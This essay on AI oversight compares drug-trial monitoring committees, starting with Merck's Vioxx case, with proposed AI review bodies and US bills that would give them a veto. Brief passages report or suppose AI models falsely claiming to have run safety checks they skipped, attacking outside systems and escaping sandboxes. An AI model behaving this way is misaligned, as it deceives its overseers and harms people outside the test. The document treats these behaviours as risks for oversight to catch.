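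The heart attack results were hard to interpret because the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib (Vioxx) was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it. The committee was also looking at many possible side effects, any of which might look alarming by chance. But Curt Furberg, an expert NPR consulted, pointed out that there was no good evidence that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA's Janet Woodcock later told PBS that Vioxx, at the high dose used in the trial, was apparently more toxic to the heart and blood vessels. The uncertainty also mattered less to the patients in the trial than to scientists, because patients assigned to rofecoxib were having more heart attacks than those assigned to naproxen, whichever explanation was right.

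The VIGOR trial had a preset stopping boundary of the O'Brien-Fleming type for stomach problems but not for heart attacks, so the committee had already seen the heart attacks when it had to decide how many were too many. The sponsors of a large hormone therapy trial avoided this problem by planning in advance how to monitor for breast cancer, the side effect they most feared.

The committee was also less independent than it should have been. Its chair, Michael Weinblatt, and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the post. A Merck employee attended the private discussions and wrote the minutes. When the committee asked for an analysis of the heart problems, Merck at first wanted to wait. Weinblatt insisted, then accepted a plan that counted only events reported up to a month before the trial ended. As a result, the published article omitted three of the 20 heart attacks. Soon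 afterwards Weinblatt signed a consulting contract with Merck for 12 days' work at $5,000 a day.

Weinblatt said he had used his independent medical judgement throughout and that the committee had finished its work before he took the contract. Merck's lawyer said the employee's presence had not stifled discussion. Neither the money nor the employee's presence proves that the members reasoned in bad faith, and a fully independent committee might also have found the naproxen theory persuasive. But at the second step of the four-step model, taking the warning seriously, members with ties to Merck accepted an innocent explanation on thin evidence.

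Rofecoxib stayed on sale until 30 September 2004, when Merck withdrew it after the monitoring board of another trial recommended stopping that trial because of heart problems. The trial was testing rofecoxib against placebo for preventing colon polyps (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). More than 80 million people had used the drug by the time it was withdrawn. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* applies the polyp trial's excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to all of them and estimates a possible 1.3 million extra cases. This is probably much too high, because many people took the drug only briefly for acute pain, but even a small fraction of that number would be a disaster.

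A flawed committee may still have been better than none. Merck also tested rofecoxib against placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory problems. In April 2001 its own analysis of two such trials found 34 deaths on the drug and 12 on placebo. In July it sent the FDA a different analysis, with 29 deaths on the drug and 17 on placebo, which made the risk look smaller. This analysis apparently left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment, though that cannot explain the higher placebo count. When the FDA asked questions in December, Merck disclosed that one of the trials had no monitoring board (Medical Xpress, 2008), which meant that the people who could see the deaths in that trial worked for Merck.

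### How an AI release compares with a trial

Like a trial's early data, a developer's test results are private, and a launch gives reviewers a definite point to act on them. But the developer's managers see the results before the reviewers do. For example, company leaders brief OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on evaluations after forming their own view of them.

AI developers would find it difficult to copy the secrecy of a drug trial. Nobody redesigns a drug halfway through a trial, so the sponsor loses little by not knowing the results. But AI engineers need test results to fix a model. SecureBio's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra were useful because OpenAI saw them within days and fixed the fault. A developer could still send the results of its final tests to an outside committee before its own managers saw them.

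A trial also has an agreed measure of harm, such as the number of deaths. AI testers count incidents such as false data labels and attempts to attack outside systems, but nobody has established how many of these should stop a launch or how to weigh them against a model's benefits. Developers most fear a catastrophe, which may never occur in any test, so a committee could not wait for cases to accumulate.

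A release also lacks a proper control group. Developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor, which leaves much the same ambiguity as comparing rofecoxib with naproxen, since a model can look safe because the earlier one was bad. A company could give the new model to a random half of its customers and compare serious incidents, but this would miss much of the danger. A drug mainly harms the person who takes it, whereas someone who uses a model to attack a hospital harms people in neither group.

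Preset rules would be easier to borrow from clinical trials. Before the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could have promised to delay the launch if the model attacked outside targets in more than 1% of runs. Clearer instructions cut Astra's rate from 12% to 0.4%, so the promise would have had to specify the instructions too. Otherwise, someone could have chosen the more convenient figure later. The testers would still have to keep the tasks secret, as with the US government's classified test.

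The FDA warns that a data monitoring committee may be of little use in a short trial, because the trial can end before the committee has met. If safety still requires a committee, the agency suggests planned pauses, such as one before doctors raise the dose. An AI developer that first gives a model to a few partners could also pause before public release, so that a committee can read the incident reports.

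## Proposals for an AI review body with a binding veto

AI developers lose much less by ignoring advice than drug companies do, so several researchers and members of Congress want a review body whose decisions are binding. Their designs range from a board created by a single company to a new federal agency, but most include something weaker than a veto, such as a short delay or an emergency order.

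### Boards and supervisors set up by the companies

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out options for a company-level board rather than recommending a single design. It covers five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. Overseeing model releases is one possible responsibility.

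Earlier company boards had a poor record. Google disbanded an outside advisory council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, because of protests over its membership. In 2022 nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for drones armed with its Tasers. A company can bind itself, as Meta did when it promised to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. But restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas stopping a frontier model could cost a developer billions.

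Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with disclosure. They want every developer to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
2. Which outsiders check the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. How will people keep control if AI starts producing new AI too quickly for them to review?

An answer counts only if it names a person, gives a date and a number that someone else can measure, and describes a stop that the company has used or has tested in front of outsiders. A company that has done neither can say so. For the third question, a company would publish how long it took to build each model and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. The danger is "review debt" rather than slow review itself. This debt builds up when a company starts on its next model before resolving serious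 doubts about the last one.

Publication is the first of three proposed steps and the only one requested now, because a company can take it alone without slowing down. The second is a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop the company from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). The third is a law, because a company facing an expensive stop could leave the contract or move the work abroad. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may gain if the idea spreads.

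Under the contract, the supervisor could impose only a short emergency stop, and any extension would have to come from an independent body. But the body that Rosenbacke and colleagues sketch, with five to seven members on three-year terms, does not evaluate models. It judges companies' public answers, and it can pressure companies only through publicity. It would need technical staff and a new mandate before it could sensibly decide whether to extend a stop.

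### A committee modelled on research ethics boards

Sahoo and colleagues want AI researchers' institutions to have a veto similar to that of institutional review boards, which must approve federally funded research on people in the United States before it starts. Those boards were set up after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Because Sahoo and colleagues are concerned about military use, their veto covers who may receive or deploy a piece of research and leaves scientists free to do the work and publish it. The veto does not cover a company's release of a frontier model, although the procedure could be adapted.

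One proposal describes a sample university committee with eight members: three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two representatives of affected communities, and a lawyer. The committee needs five votes to block a use and has 30 days to decide. It may act only on credible evidence of a use listed in advance, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

Sahoo and colleagues admit that ethics boards vary in quality and can fall under the influence of the institutions they serve. The boards also consider only risks to a study's participants and have no say in how others use the published results. A board with the same remit would be badly suited to frontier AI, which may endanger people who have never used it. The evidence that ethics boards work is thin, because the paper mainly compares research from before and after the boards were created, and attitudes to consent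 changed over the same period.

Another of their precedents, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is a partly successful veto. The number of nuclear-armed states rose from five to nine, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003. But some forecasts had predicted 20 to 30 such states by the 1980s.

### A federal review agency

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes an agency created by Congress and built around CAISI. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If a credible, acute threat emerged, it could conduct a 72-hour emergency review and impose a temporary order, then justify the order in writing within 30 days. He concedes that nobody can test a model from scratch in 72 hours, so the agency would check one claim, such as Amazon's about Fable 5, against results from its earlier review.

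The remedies become stricter as the danger grows. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would have to repair the flaw and monitor use. For a model that gave moderate help to criminals, the developer might have to limit access and keep fuller logs. The agency would temporarily restrict a highly dangerous model whose safeguards users could bypass, and would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. This range is probably the design's best feature, because reviewers who can only approve or forbid a launch may let a doubtful model through when a ban seems excessive.

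Rasser proposes unclassified written findings and fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders to limit political misuse. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* suggests a simpler division of labour. CAISI would review models, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict one only after a written CAISI finding. The paper also identifies a risk, under either design, that companies will stop telling CAISI about problems if doing so can lead to a restriction. Reviews should therefore not depend on what companies volunteer.

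### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed reviews of this kind for at least two years. A defunct bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office and banned the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing. It went to a committee that September and has not been debated on the floor, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

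The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the most detailed of the 2026 bills. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

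The verifier could not itself stop a model. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophic risk means a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Representative Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), explains that no federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. This would rule out another export-control letter like the one Anthropic received, unless officials gave a different reason.

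Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order.

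Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the trigger as a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", whereas Tom's Hardware describes it as a deployed model that causes such harm. The secretary could act before anyone was hurt under the first wording, but could only recall a model that had already caused such harm under the second. Under both, a cabinet member would make the decision rather than an independent body.

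Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler followed with the American AI Security Act on 18 September. According to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, developers would have to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The agency would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills describes a compulsory review but does not describe any power to refuse a release.

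None of these bills has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft released on 4 December, would require independent testing before a system's use or deployment and ban the most dangerous systems. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

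The table compares the four designs that come with a worked-out procedure.

| Design | Who appoints the decision-maker | What triggers review | What it may stop | For how long | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues: supervisor under contract | Not settled, but the developer could not dismiss the supervisor | A concern about an action on a published list | Large training runs, releases of very capable models, agents leaving the sandbox | A short emergency stop, which the independent body can extend | A fast appeal, with no appeal body named |
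| Sahoo and colleagues: university committee | Election by researchers or an open appointment process | A request from a committee member, a faculty member or a community representative | Transfer or deployment for listed harmful uses | Until lifted, with a yearly review | A university board that includes outside experts |
| Rasser: federal agency | Not specified | Every frontier release, or an acute threat | A release, in whole or in part | A 30-day review; emergency orders lapse if the agency misses its deadlines | The courts |
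| FRONTIER Act: emergency order | The president, with the Senate's consent, appoints the commerce secretary | A verifier's referral or the secretary's own finding | Development, release or internal use | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | A Commerce Department hearing, then the federal courts in Washington |

### A warning two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 15 March 2027. On 1 March, an outside evaluator reports that in 15 of 500 test runs the model claimed to have completed safety checks it had skipped. Managers consider this minor because no harm followed, the tasks were artificial, and the previous model did the same in 10 of 500 runs.

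Under the contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the evaluator belongs to the supervisor's team. A warning goes to a named executive, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. If the executive and the board each take three working days, both can reject the warning by 9 March. The supervisor can still stop the launch if the model exceeds the ability level set in the contract. This helps when a warning is discounted, because someone who takes it seriously can act on it. But the independent body must soon decide whether to extend the stop, and it has no technical staff to advise it on whether 15 false claims matter.

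Rasser's agency would already have the model, because it would have begun its 30-day review on 13 February to finish by 15 March. The warning would arrive about halfway through. Officials could then repeat the test and choose a modest remedy, such as requiring fuller logs or banning the model's use for safety checks until the developer fixes the fault.

Rasser places the burden of proof on the government, and the agency would have difficulty meeting it. By the rough formula used for clinical trials, the difference between 15 and 10 false claims gives a *z* of 1, which could easily be due to chance. The agency could confirm that the model makes false claims, but not that it makes more than its predecessor. If the company had to prove safety, as a drug maker does, its managers would have to explain why any rate of false reports of safety checks was acceptable.

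If the evaluator were the licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act and decided on 1 March that its last favourable report no longer held, the following deadlines would apply.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 March | The verifier sends a supplemental report to the company and the Commerce Department |
| 15 March | The company replies, and the model launches |
| 22 March | The verifier gives its opinion of the reply |
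| 29 March | The company sends its response and the verifier's opinion to the department |

The verification rules don't require the company to delay the launch. They impose fines if a company shuts out its verifier or fails to respond, but not if it responds and disagrees. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted into the scheme, could sue if the launch also broke the company's published safety framework, which the bill would make binding. An emergency order would require an imminent catastrophic risk, and 15 false claims in a test fall far short of that.

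The bill would also make developers report "critical safety incidents", including some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not deception in tests designed to provoke it. Without this exclusion, every well-designed test could produce a reportable incident, and developers might run fewer tests. But the first signs of deception are most likely to appear in these tests. Of the three designs, the FRONTIER Act allows the longest stops but would do the least before launch about signs of deception found this way.

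### Competitors who are not bound

If a veto binds only one company, its rivals can go ahead and take its customers. The toy model by Sahoo and colleagues includes a formula for this pressure. Each organisation chooses a level of restraint, *r*, from 0 to 1, while its competitors average *r̄*. With the paper's illustrative values, its payoff is:

*U* = 0.8(1 − *r*)*r̄* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

The first term is the advantage of holding back less when rivals are careful, the second is the prestige from restraint, and the third is the loss from restraint. The best choice is *r* = (0.3 − 0.8*r̄*)/1.2, or zero if that is negative. If everyone chooses this way, restraint settles at 0.15. The paper assumes that a veto raises everyone's restraint to the required level.

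The objection is that a veto may not bind every company. If there are two companies and a veto holds one at a restraint level of 0.8, the formula gives −0.28 for the other, so the other abandons restraint altogether. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a veto that binds only a careful company could make its rival more reckless.

Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the stops should take effect only once an agreed number of companies have signed, as with a treaty. They also hope that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers will insist on supervision. A law would not depend on signatures, though it could not bind a Chinese company selling in other countries. Rasser says that his 30-day review would mostly run alongside tests that companies already do, and that passing it could help American models sell abroad. That sales benefit is plausible with banks and governments,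 but less so with customers who choose mainly on price.

The objection is much stronger against long delays than short ones. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 and released a successor seven weeks later, so a leading developer can probably survive a two-week delay.

### The shortage of independent experts

Reviewers have to understand frontier models, and most people who do have worked for a company that builds them or may want to. According to Rasser, CAISI has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that it needs $84 million a year, and suggests higher pay and staff on loan from the NSA and national laboratories. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require reviewers to declare their interests and to wait before moving to or from an AI laboratory. They accept that these rules would reduce reviewers' dependence on the AI laboratories and make it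 easier to see, but would not end it.

The commerce official who licenses verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have to find them independent of the AI industry. But each developer would choose and hire its own verifier. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions, and that Andersen approved the company's accounts before Enron collapsed.

Fathom, which supports the bill, replies that competing verifiers can improve their methods and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails. A verifier would keep its licence after such a failure if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This gives verifiers a good reason to put warnings in writing. But catastrophes are rare and verifiers always need to keep their clients, so a client's wishes may influence a verifier more than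 the risk of losing its licence. The department could remove much of that pressure by assigning verifiers to developers.

Outside experts also need insiders to tell them where to look. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the bill dropped the whistleblower protections that an earlier draft included. Employees could still report incidents confidentially, but they would have less protection if their employer identified them.

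### Models used inside the company

A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test. The American AI Security Act and Rasser's regular review have this weakness. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers must also assess internal use, and the secretary can suspend it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cover internal use through stops on large training runs and on agents leaving the sandbox.

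A review body with enough legal reach could still be too slow. A verifier has seven days to send an urgent report, but an agent can break into an outside system within hours. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest requiring two people to approve a system before it runs if it can act faster than people can respond. A developer could also set rules in advance, as in a clinical trial, for ending a test automatically.

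The review body should concentrate on the largest training runs and on agents that could reach real systems, rather than review every experiment. Engineers run a great many experiments, including those that make models safer, and a committee that had to approve them all would either slow this work badly or start approving experiments without reading the files.

### A body that never says no

A review body that approves everything can make matters worse if people trust a model because the body exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect something similar to happen with their own proposal. They predict that every laboratory will express support, most will publish something fluent, and investors will conclude that someone is handling the problem.

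They compare this with the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood. The Church stripped the office of its power in 1983 and then created saints much faster. The comparison is suggestive, but John Paul II changed the procedure partly because he wanted more saints, so the rise does not show how many weak candidates an advocate would have stopped.

The proposed remedies are more useful than the analogy. The supervisor would have to record its decisions not to act as well as its stops, and others would review them. A company would have to disclose if nobody had ever used or tested its stop mechanism. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish redacted copies of their verifiers' regular reports, so outsiders could see whether a verifier had ever found anything wrong.

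Testing the stop mechanism would show whether it works and whether the right person can be reached, but not whether that person would hold back a launch worth billions. A harder test would be to plant a known fault in the evidence for a launch, without telling the reviewers, and see whether they find it and use their veto before the release date.
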